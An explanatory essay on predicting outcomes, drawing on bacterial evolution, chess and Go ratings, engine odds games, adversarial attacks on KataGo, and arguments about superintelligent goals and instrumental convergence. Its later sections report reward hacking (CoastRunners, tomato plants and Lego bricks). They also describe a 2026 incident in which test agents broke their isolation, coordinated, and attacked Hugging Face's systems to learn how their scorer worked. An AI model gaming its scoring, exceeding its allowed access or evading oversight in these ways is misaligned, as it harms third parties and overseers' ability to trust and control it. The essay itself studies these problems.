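The difference shows when someone interferes with each process. If a road closes, the driver finds another way to the airport. If someone moves the hole halfway up the pinball table, most balls still roll to the bottom. Swapping the fair coin for a weighted one changes the share of heads, and nothing brings it back to half. The visitor can predict where the drive will end without knowing the layout of the city, but predicting where the pinball will end up requires knowing the shape of the machine.

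Selection towards a target doesn't require intelligence either. A thermostat set to 20°C switches the heating on and off at times that nobody can predict exactly, because they depend on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is still easy to predict. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. On a cold enough day, the room will get cold even with the heating running constantly.

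Averaging and selection can also work together. In a long match, a player's lucky and unlucky games partly cancel out, so it is safer to predict that the stronger player will win the match than that they will win the first game.

### Bacteria that improve on schedule

Yudkowsky preferred the term "optimization process" because he thought "intelligence" was too narrow for everything that produces results in this way. His example of an unintelligent optimization process was natural selection. Nobody can predict the exact form of the next organism, but variants that leave more offspring become more common. Natural selection has no wishes and can't look ahead, so it is a useful test of whether unpredictable steps can lead to a predictable result without planning.

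The biologist Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment gives unusually good measurements. Researchers grow twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks. Every day, they move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid containing a small amount of glucose, and the bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out, about 6.6 generations later. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which they can later thaw and compare with others. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the experiment had reached 73,500 generations when researchers froze the populations themselves because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

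To measure fitness, the researchers have bacteria from an evolved population compete with a reference strain in the same flask, then divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's. A fitness of 1.5 means that the evolved bacteria grew 50% faster.

An earlier analysis had fitted two curves to the average fitness over the first 50,000 generations, measured against the original ancestor. With $w$ for fitness and $t$ for the number of generations, the curves were

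$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}.$$

The first, a hyperbolic curve, levels off and can never pass about 1.70. The second, a power law, rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. Both fitted the data well, though the power law fitted better. When the researchers fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later ones well, while the hyperbolic curve consistently predicted too little improvement.

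*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested the curves again with more than 1,100 new competitions, using bacteria from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Nine of the twelve populations were usable, and average fitness rose in all nine over both intervals.

| Generations | Gain predicted by hyperbolic curve | Gain predicted by power law | Measured gain |
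|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The power law came much closer, but its forecast for the whole period was still too low, by more than chance would easily explain. The last 10,000 generations are the fairest test, because the earlier analysis had used data up to generation 50,000. In those generations, the power law predicted about two thirds of the measured gain and the hyperbolic curve about a fifth.

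The mutations behind these gains were far less predictable. Lenski and colleagues note that very few are identical at the DNA sequence level, even in genes where most or all of the populations acquired helpful mutations. Someone who had studied one population's DNA could have guessed some of the genes that would change in another, but rarely the exact change. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* finds the same pattern across several experiments, with populations adapting to the same conditions often undergoing different DNA changes while their gains in fitness are highly repeatable.

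Experiments with yeast suggest why the gains are so regular. In *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity*, Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014) evolved populations from 64 closely related strains and sequenced 104 of the resulting clones. The starting strain did not restrict which mutations came later. But a helpful mutation consistently had a smaller effect in a fitter strain, whatever part of the cell's biology the mutation altered. The size of the next improvement therefore depended mostly on how fit the strain already was, and much less on which mutations had made it fit.

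These results support the claim that selection can make an outcome predictable when the steps are not. However, knowing that selection favours fitter bacteria gives only the direction of change. To predict how much fitness would rise, the researchers needed measurements spanning tens of thousands of generations, and even then the hyperbolic curve, which also fitted the data well, gave far too low a forecast. Averaging also helped, since the figures in the table combine nine populations. Individual populations typically differed in fitness by several per cent, and the three with greatly raised mutation rates were fitter than the other six at every test.

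The forecaster also has to describe the result correctly. A forecast that the bacteria in this experiment would get better at beating their ancestor was right. *The stagnation paradox* warns that people often misread this rising fitness to mean that the newer bacteria grow faster even when each strain has its own flask. In fact, evolved populations grown separately under the standard conditions produce fewer cells than their ancestor, so a forecast that they would become more numerous would have been wrong.

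The table omits the population that produced the biggest surprise. The researchers add citrate to the liquid in the flasks for chemical reasons, and the original bacteria could not feed on it under these conditions. One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on it. This made the usual way of measuring fitness unsuitable for that population, so Lenski and colleagues had to leave it out and could not use it to test either curve's forecasts.

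## What chess and Go show about forecasting the winner

Chess players have a standard way to turn past results into a forecast of the next one. Each player has an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which rises after good results and falls after bad ones. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. The formula contains nothing about openings, style or the position on the board, so someone who can't play chess can use it as well as a grandmaster can.

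The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, applied the formula to an amateur's chances against an engine. The amateur was titotal, with a strength of about 1100 on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation. The engine was Stockfish 14, with an estimated rating of 3549. The amateur's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(3549 - 1100)/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{6.12}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}300{,}000}.$$

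Nobody has tested this figure by playing the games. At ten minutes a game, without a break, 1.3 million games would take about 25 years. Most of the evidence for the formula comes from players who are fairly close in strength, since they usually play each other, and the formula may be inaccurate for a gap this large. The engine's rating is also uncertain, because engines play mainly against other engines, and converting their ratings to the human scale takes a chain of comparisons, each with its own error. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700, which would change the figure to about 1 in 3.2 million.

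An expected score also counts draws, so it isn't the same as a chance of winning. An amateur who drew one game in every 660,000 and lost all the others would have the same expected score without ever winning. And when a probability is this small, causes unrelated to chess start to matter. titotal guessed that the real chance was lower than the formula gives and roughly equal to the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. The formula justifies great confidence that the engine will win, but the figure of 1.3 million is an extrapolation.

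### Can one number rank every player?

Elo ratings make a stronger claim than that some players are better than others. Dividing A's expected score by B's gives

$$\frac{E_A}{E_B} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400},$$

and these ratios multiply along a chain of players. If A scores 75% against B, the ratio is 3 to 1. If B also scores 75% against C, the formula predicts 9 to 1, or 90%, for A against C, even if A and C have never met.

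The formula's prediction could be wrong. If three people played rock, paper, scissors against each other, and one always chose rock, one paper and one scissors, each would beat one opponent and lose to the other. The formula would therefore give them equal ratings and predict a 50% chance of winning in every match, when the real chance is always 0% or 100%.

Yudkowsky makes an argument about forecasting the winner in his short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, a title one step below grandmaster. A young woman called Tessa points out that a 40% chance would require a rating of about 2330, far above his own. He objects that no single number could sum up his style, because one player is good at forks, another knows a particular opening, and anyone can sleep badly before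 a game. He loses to the Master, who edits an essay on his laptop during the game.

Tessa says that if one chess player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third. This is true of chess, though it didn't have to be, and she doesn't claim that a player's brain contains a number. She imagines comparing two players' likely moves in every position that might arise between them, and drawing an arrow for each position towards whoever would play better. If nine arrows in ten point to the same player, a rating will usually predict the winner, even though it leaves out nearly everything about how each player plays.

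apriiori, in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, replied that the arrows are harder to define than Tessa assumes. The best move can depend on the opponent. Elite players study each other's favourite openings, and they may choose a slightly inferior line because the opponent won't have prepared for it. In principle, someone could memorize a sequence of moves that beats a particular engine, as long as the engine always answers in the same way. That person would beat the engine every time without being good at chess. Even so, apriiori accepts that a large gap in rating indicates a real gap in skill, and that ratings mostly work.

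How often cycles occur seems to depend on the level of play. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) proposed that many games have a main scale of skill, with rock-paper-scissors relations among strategies at about the same level. These relations become rarer as play approaches perfection, much as a spinning top narrows to its point. If they are right, Mr. Humman is wrong because differences of style can matter a great deal between two middling players of similar strength but don't save a club player from a Master.

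### Taking pieces from the stronger side

A rating difference forecasts the result of a chess game when both sides start with the same pieces. Players of very different strengths often play odds games, in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing. titotal wanted to know how many pieces Stockfish would have to start without before a player rated 1100 could beat it.

The method was simple. titotal removed the pieces in the board editor on Lichess and played against the strongest computer setting there, which looked 22 moves deep and took one second a move. These were the results:

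| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | Result for titotal | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 1 loss | 90% |
| Two bishops | 4 described | 2 wins, 2 losses | 50% |
| Rook | about 50 | 1 win, after a long run of losses | 2% |

A few games with only a knight missing were all hopeless losses.

The samples are small. With nine wins in ten games, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and two wins in four games is weak evidence for any particular rate. The rook figure is probably a little too high, because titotal kept playing until the first win and then stopped counting. But the broad pattern is hard to dismiss, because a player with almost no chance from an equal start won nearly every game with an extra queen.

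The winning plan was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, titotal began with 39 points against 30. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, the count was 27 against 18. The lead was still 9 points, but it had grown from 30% to 50% of Stockfish's total, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

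An extra rook helped titotal far less against Stockfish than two extra bishops did, though it is worth only one point less. Rooks start in the corners and usually come into play late, so in the opening titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the extra rook could join in, titotal had lost most of the lead. A forecaster who counts the pieces carefully can still misjudge who will win if they don't know when each piece becomes useful.

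titotal also quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who has long experience of odds games, on how much a handicap is worth. His answer depends on the weaker player:

| Weaker player's level | Approximate rating gap that an extra knight makes up for |
|---|---|
| International Master | 1,000 |
| 1800 | 600 |
| 1400 | 400 |
| 1100 | 300 |
| 900 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-old | 50 |

Strong players rarely lose a piece by accident, so they usually keep an extra knight for the whole game. Beginners give pieces away so often that being one piece ahead hardly matters. As a child, titotal often lost to a much stronger father who started without his queen.

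These figures seem inconsistent with titotal's results. Under the Elo formula, a player would need a rating of about 3930 to score 90% against Stockfish from an equal start. The extra queen was therefore worth about 2,800 points to an 1100 player, though Kaufman puts an extra knight at only 300 points for someone of that level. A queen is not worth nine times as much as a knight. Kaufman was describing games between people, and a likely explanation for the gap is that Stockfish plays much worse without its queen than its rating suggests.

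### Engines that set traps

Readers of titotal's article suspected the same thing. Stockfish chooses its moves assuming the opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, it calculates that every move loses against perfect play and picks the one that loses least badly. A human master in the same position would keep the game complicated and wait for the amateur to make a mistake. Stockfish doesn't account for the amateur's weakness, so it won't play a slightly worse move that the amateur would probably answer badly.

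Some volunteers who work with Leela, the open-source engine, have since built versions that do take risks of this kind. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine expect weaker play from its opponent. According to Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, who runs the programs on his home computers, the big improvements came from training new networks for particular handicaps. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the training games, described the method in the same discussion:

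1. A Leela network plays with a piece missing against a network trained to imitate people, such as Maia.
2. The two never swap sides, so the new network learns strong play for the side with the handicap and human play for the other side.
3. In a real game, the program searches for moves that a person is likely to answer badly. A technique called search contempt stops it from assuming better replies as it looks further ahead.
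4. An ordinary search runs alongside this one, to prevent the program from making blunders of its own.

Developers used 100,000 training games at first and later 400,000 or more. If the search runs for too long, it finds the correct replies to its own traps and stops setting those traps.

The programs also avoid exchanges, which is the opposite of what titotal did. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, explained that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. Lichess describes Leela retreating a knight to avoid a trade, even though this makes its position worse, and choosing strange pawn structures that people have little experience of. A forecaster who expected the objectively best move would predict such moves badly, even though Leela still wins games with them.

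The programs improved quickly. In March 2024, the Czech grandmaster David Navara beat Leela 7–3 when it played without a knight (Sadler, 2024, *GM David Navara*). The following winter, the grandmaster Awonder Liang lost a match with the same advantage. *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* gives his FIDE rating as 2687 and describes him as the highest-rated player on record to accept an extra knight from an engine. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, then lost by a much wider margin, though Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, thought he had done much better than other top grandmasters.

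| When | Missing from Leela's side | Opponent | Time for the human, plus extra per move | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | Knight | Liang | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
| May 2025 | Knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 22–9 |

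Losing at rook odds surprised Nakamura, who had expected the larger handicap to make more difference. He did draw a match at an even shorter time limit against the version that plays without a queen.

These results depend heavily on the time limit. In ten games at three minutes, Liang won none, drew four and lost six. He had more time in the other four, and the totals in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) imply that he won one, drew three and lost none. Leela plays quickly whatever the limit is, so extra time helps only the human.

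The Jerusalem event is the best test with slow games. Its organisers paid prizes for wins and draws, and the players sat together in a club, which ruled out secret help from an engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%, against opponents with an average FIDE rating of 2166. Under the Elo formula, a player with that expected score is rated 155 points above the opposition, so Leela without a rook performed at about 2321. In three-minute games against some of the world's top 50 players, the same program performed at about 2909, so a forecaster who ignored the time limit would have been wrong by nearly 600 points.

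Every player who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem scored at least 97% for accuracy on Lichess, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some of the losers scored 90% to 92%. Kaufman estimates that at this slow pace, a player would need a rating of about 2400 to break even with Leela at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

The latest results involve a larger handicap, in which Leela starts without its queen and its opponent starts without a knight. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score over 30 games at these odds. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the program scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them at three minutes a side. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move. International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 further games, and only Jeffery Xiong,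 whose FIDE rating for fast chess is over 2700, made a winning score. He won 20–14 after a losing first day. Players took more than 70 moves on average to beat the program.

*Queen for Knight challenge* reports that players below the level of FIDE Master, the title under International Master, generally can't win a match of fast games against a program playing without its queen. titotal, rated more than a thousand points below that level, beat Stockfish easily with the same advantage, though the comparison isn't exact because the limits on thinking time differed. Kaufman, at 78, usually loses to the queenless program in fast games but usually beats it in slower ones.

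Leela's results in casual Lichess games probably make it look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of thousands of these games, suggests that people move on to a harder handicap once they win regularly, while those who keep losing stay and try again. People also tend to copy the program's speed, and may resign early because nothing is at stake. But Leela still loses if its handicap is large enough. One reader of the analysis, who had played about fifteen normal games of chess in their life, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

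titotal's experiment correctly showed that missing pieces can outweigh a huge difference in rating. It didn't show how many pieces that takes, because it measured the limits of one program that wasn't built for the task. Stockfish's rating was an accurate summary of its results, but all of those results came from games with equal pieces.

### Why professionals expected AlphaGo to lose

A forecast of Nakamura's match based on Navara's 7–3 win thirteen months earlier, in 2024, would have favored the wrong side. Professional Go players made a similar mistake in 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. For decades, computers had been much weaker at Go than the best humans.

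In January 2016, the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0 the previous October, and that it would play Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, in March. Professionals studied the published games against Fan and saw mistakes that they thought Lee would punish. Many expected Lee to win, and he himself predicted a score of 5–0 or 4–1 in his favour, but AlphaGo won 4–1.

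AlphaGo's five straight wins against Fan showed only that it was a good deal stronger than Fan. A player rated 400 points above Fan would be expected to win 91% of games against him, and so would win all five about 62% of the time. A player rated 800 points above him would win all five about 95% of the time. Five straight wins would be unsurprising in either case, so they were weak evidence of how much stronger AlphaGo was.

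Professionals based their forecasts on AlphaGo's moves against Fan, and they may have judged those moves well, but the program that played them was five months out of date. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, gives Elo ratings of 3144 for the version that beat Fan and 3739 for the version that beat Lee. By the Elo formula, the later version would score about 97% against the earlier one. The researchers used the result of Lee's match to calculate these ratings, so they don't independently prove that his defeat was predictable. They do suggest that the forecasters were wrong mainly because AlphaGo had improved.

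A beginner told only that Lee was the champion and AlphaGo was a computer program would probably have made the same wrong forecast. The match was hard to forecast because nobody outside DeepMind had good evidence of how strong the program was in March, not because they didn't know what moves it would play.

### A superhuman program that an amateur could beat

KataGo, an open-source Go program that had learned from millions of games against itself, was known to be strong enough to beat any human professional. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues nevertheless trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, as they report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

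Researchers trained a program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, not to be a better Go player overall. It played KataGo repeatedly and was rewarded for winning, so it learned whatever worked against that one opponent. Its most effective method leads KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect that the whole ring is in danger until it is too late, and loses all the stones in it at once.

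The attacking program is so poor at ordinary Go that amateurs can beat it. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and those players beat the attacker, which makes a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. No set of Elo ratings can describe all three results. The cycle also complicates the spinning-top picture, because KataGo was far above human level and so should have been near the narrow end, where cycles are rare.

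People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it from the attacker's games. In 2023, without a computer's help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that played online. Anyone forecasting from the players' ratings would have been almost certain that KataGo would win each game.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program.

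| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions taken from the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against attacks researchers already knew about, but none held up against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. Most of the successful new attacks used variations of the same ring. As of that work, developers could fix a known weakness in a Go program but could not promise that the fixed version had no others.

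Chess engines have weaknesses as well. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* describes a fortress, a position in which one side has fewer pieces but the other can't break through. A human can see that the game will be drawn, but Stockfish evaluates the side with more pieces as winning. Leela does no better. This hardly affects forecasts of who will win, because a weakness matters only if the opponent can reach it, and fortresses are rare and difficult to steer a top engine into from an equal start.

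Odds games make that easier. In the discussion of Nakamura's match, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a player with a Lichess rating of about 2080, described his own fourteen games against Leela at rook odds. He drew five, as many as Nakamura did, and won none. In several games, he blocked the position with pawns and shuffled his king back and forth until the game was drawn. This exploited Leela's tendency to accept a draw by repetition when it is behind.

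### When a forecaster can rely on the ratings

A forecast from ratings is reliable only if the forecaster knows the players' current strength from results under similar conditions. AlphaGo's public results were five months out of date, and Leela's results in fast games would have been a poor guide to how it would do in slow ones.

Forecasting the winner from ratings also requires that the players start with comparable resources. If one starts without a queen, the forecaster needs evidence about how well that particular player plays without one.

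Finally, the stronger player must not have an unnoticed weakness that the weaker one can exploit. A beginner can't check for this as easily as they can look up results or count pieces. KataGo's record was excellent until somebody trained a program to look for a flaw. A forecaster can only allow for the possibility. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the opponent knows a method that always beats the champion. Then the champion's chance of winning is at most 99%, however large the rating gap, just as the chance that nothing would work limited the chance of success for the agent with twenty options. To defend a figure like 1 in 1.3 million, someone would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that the opponent has no such method.

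## Whether we know what a superintelligence would aim at

Forecasting the result of a chess game requires knowing the players' goal, which the rules state. In giveaway chess, a variant, the first player to lose all their pieces wins. Someone who mistook a champion's game of giveaway chess for ordinary chess would expect the champion to keep more pieces than the opponent, and would be wrong because the champion is skilled at losing pieces.

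Even if we know that a superintelligence will get what it wants, we can't predict what kind of outcome will follow unless we also know what it wants. One agent might want to calculate digits of pi forever, and another might want to destroy every computer. The prediction that each will get what it wants would be true of both if they succeeded, but they would produce very different worlds.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that knowing how intelligent an agent is doesn't help us predict its goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a brilliant agent could care only about counting grains of sand.

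He still saw three ways to predict what a superintelligence would pursue. If its designers can give it a lasting goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they make it by copying a human brain, it may keep that person's motives. And even if we know nothing about its final goal, we may be able to predict that it will seek things that are useful for almost any goal.

### The measure and the world

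Existing systems give some evidence of how well designers can choose a goal. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers rewarded the agent for points, expecting it to learn to race. Instead, it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race.

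Anyone who knew about the training could have correctly forecast that the score would rise, but would have been wrong to forecast that the boat would get better at finishing races. The score is a measure that stands in for what the designers want. The outcome class "games with a high score" includes both well-run races and endless circles, though the designers had only the races in mind.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes similar cases. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Researchers wanted another agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it based on how high the top of the red brick was when it let go. It learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall.

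Sometimes even the measure an agent was trained on is a poor guide to what it pursues. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to pursue the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A forecaster who knew that the training had rewarded opening chests would have been wrong about both the agent's score and the resulting state of the world.

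### What the Hugging Face agents were after

A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The instructions allowed only one kind of solution to each task, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks have no such solution. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

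The research non-profit METR sent a small team to find out why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (the program that marked the tasks) rather than by stealing the answers. The agents were looking for a general way to get a pass on impossible tasks, and sought data held by Hugging Face that might help them understand the scorer.

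The distinction matters for forecasting what such agents would do next. Many of these agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. An agent in that position would have little reason to continue if it only wanted answers, but strong reason to continue if it wanted to fool the scorer.

The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they put a great deal of work into getting round this check. A forecaster who knew exactly how OpenAI would mark the tasks would still not have predicted that work, because the agents acted on their own mistaken idea of the marking. Some agents also ran experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for the others, so not every agent was simply pursuing its own score.

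The conclusion about motive is tentative. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they had AI agents analyse it, using one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for inquiries into whether particular training runs had reinforced such behaviour.

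Someone who knew before the tests that many tasks were impossible could reasonably have forecast that some agents would try to cheat, but would have had much less reason to forecast an attack on another company. Even a forecast that the cheating would succeed would have been doubtful, since the attack slowed partly because it had produced nothing useful for tricking the scorer.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from cases like the tomatoes about more capable systems, which can understand what people mean. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, whether it would do this if it were a superintelligence with that aim. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

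The reply shows that a model can recognise the flaw in such a plan, which the boat-racing agent could not have done, but not what a model will do in the middle of a long task. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined in anyway because they expected it to be useful and were inclined to help the other agents. A forecaster therefore needs evidence that a model will act on what people want, as well as evidence that it understands what they want.

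### Forecasting without knowing the goal

Some writers have tried to predict what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expected them to try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, because these things help with almost any goal.

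Bostrom developed the idea but disliked the word "drive". Most people file a tax return because it keeps them out of trouble that would get in the way of their other plans, and nobody would call this a drive. His version is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. He listed five:

1. Survival, because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal.
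2. Keeping its present final goals, because an agent whose goals change will stop working towards the old ones.
3. Better reasoning and more information.
4. Better technology.
5. More resources, such as matter, energy and computing power.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's summary of why an agent would try to survive, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of Atari games, where staying alive helps an agent whether it wants to complete the game or just satisfy its curiosity.

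Bostrom attached conditions to the list. A software agent that can copy itself may not care whether any one copy survives, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. The Hugging Face agents that put their own tasks at risk for the others fit this description fairly well, and a forecast that each agent would protect itself would have been wrong. Bostrom also thought that competition between equally powerful agents could change the argument in ways nobody yet understood.

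He was clear that the thesis doesn't make behaviour easy to predict. A superintelligence might pursue resources by a plan nobody had thought of, perhaps using physics nobody had discovered. We could predict that it would pursue them, but not the specific actions it would take. We would be like the beginner facing the champion, except that the beginner also knows the champion's final goal.

People may be more certain of an agent's strategies than of its goals. Arbital illustrates this with explorers who find a giant alien machine and have no idea what it is for. They notice hard metal pipes, which keep their shape, and superconducting cables, which carry electrical power efficiently. They could infer that someone very intelligent designed the machine, because its parts do useful jobs well whatever the power is for.

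The example shows that people can recognise good means without knowing the end. But the explorers have the machine in front of them, while a forecaster has to say in advance what a superintelligence will build or seek. The explorers also need to recognise the parts. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the case of someone in the eleventh century who, even with the blueprint for a modern air conditioner, would lack the physics to see why it works. A superintelligence's machinery could be equally hard for us to interpret. "It will gather energy" is a safer forecast than "it will build pipes" because it relies less on our own knowledge of engineering.

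### A theorem about keeping options open

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical version of the argument. They treated power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Thorstad sets out their results in a slightly simplified form, leaving out agents that choose partly at random. For a state $s$, they defined power as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

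Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total reward the agent could collect from there on, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's value by $\gamma$. $E$ is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula excludes the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

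The theorem that bears most directly on behaviour compares two actions, $a$ and $b$. It assumes that:

1. The world has a finite number of states, and each action takes the agent from one state to another.
2. The reward depends only on the current state, and $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1.
3. The agent acts optimally, collecting the largest total reward it can.
4. No other action available at that point leads to any of the states that $a$ or $b$ leads to.
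5. The options after $a$ include a copy of the options after $b$. This means that if we swap the labels of some pairs of states, every pattern of visits that was possible after $b$ is also possible after $a$.

Suppose we assign any probabilities to a finite number of reward functions, then shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. Some shuffles make $a$ more likely than $b$ to be optimal, and others do the reverse. The theorem guarantees that the first group is at least as large as the second.

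Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good, or enter a room with two places and stay in whichever it likes. It is patient, with $\gamma$ close to 1, so it cares almost entirely about where it ends up. We can assign rewards of 0, 1 and 2 to being off and to the two places in six ways. In four of the six, a place in the room gets the highest reward, so the agent avoids switching itself off. With nine places in the room, it would avoid switching itself off in nine cases out of ten.

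This result is about staying switched on. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Thorstad objects that the count depends on how we describe being switched off. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose Dreamland. A defender could reply that any sensible agent would regard the Dreamland states as much the same. But then we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states, which the original argument relied on.

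He also points out that an agent pursues its own goal, not shuffled versions of it. If its actual rewards favour switching off, it will switch off, even if most shuffles would have kept it running. The count helps a forecaster only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other versions. Training doesn't assign rewards to states at random, so somebody would need to show that its results are similar enough to a random draw.

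Defenders have some evidence from trained systems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 finding that language models fine-tuned to maximise the reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. It also warns that, because power often helps a system earn reward, punishing the system for visibly seeking power could teach it to do so discreetly. If so, the tendency could be harder to remove than Dreamland suggests.

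### Whether useful means are worth pursuing

Bostrom argued that because resources would help most agents, most agents would probably pursue them. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that this doesn't follow. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because that would take time and he might fail. An agent that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to build up resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

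Bostrom answered a related worry about agents with modest goals. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could always use more resources to keep checking that it had made 32, provided that this cost it nothing it cared about. He expected the cost of resources to fall steeply as technology improved. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs has assumed something about the agent's desires. Unlike the paperclip maker, the milk deliverer has a deadline, so extra checking could make it late.

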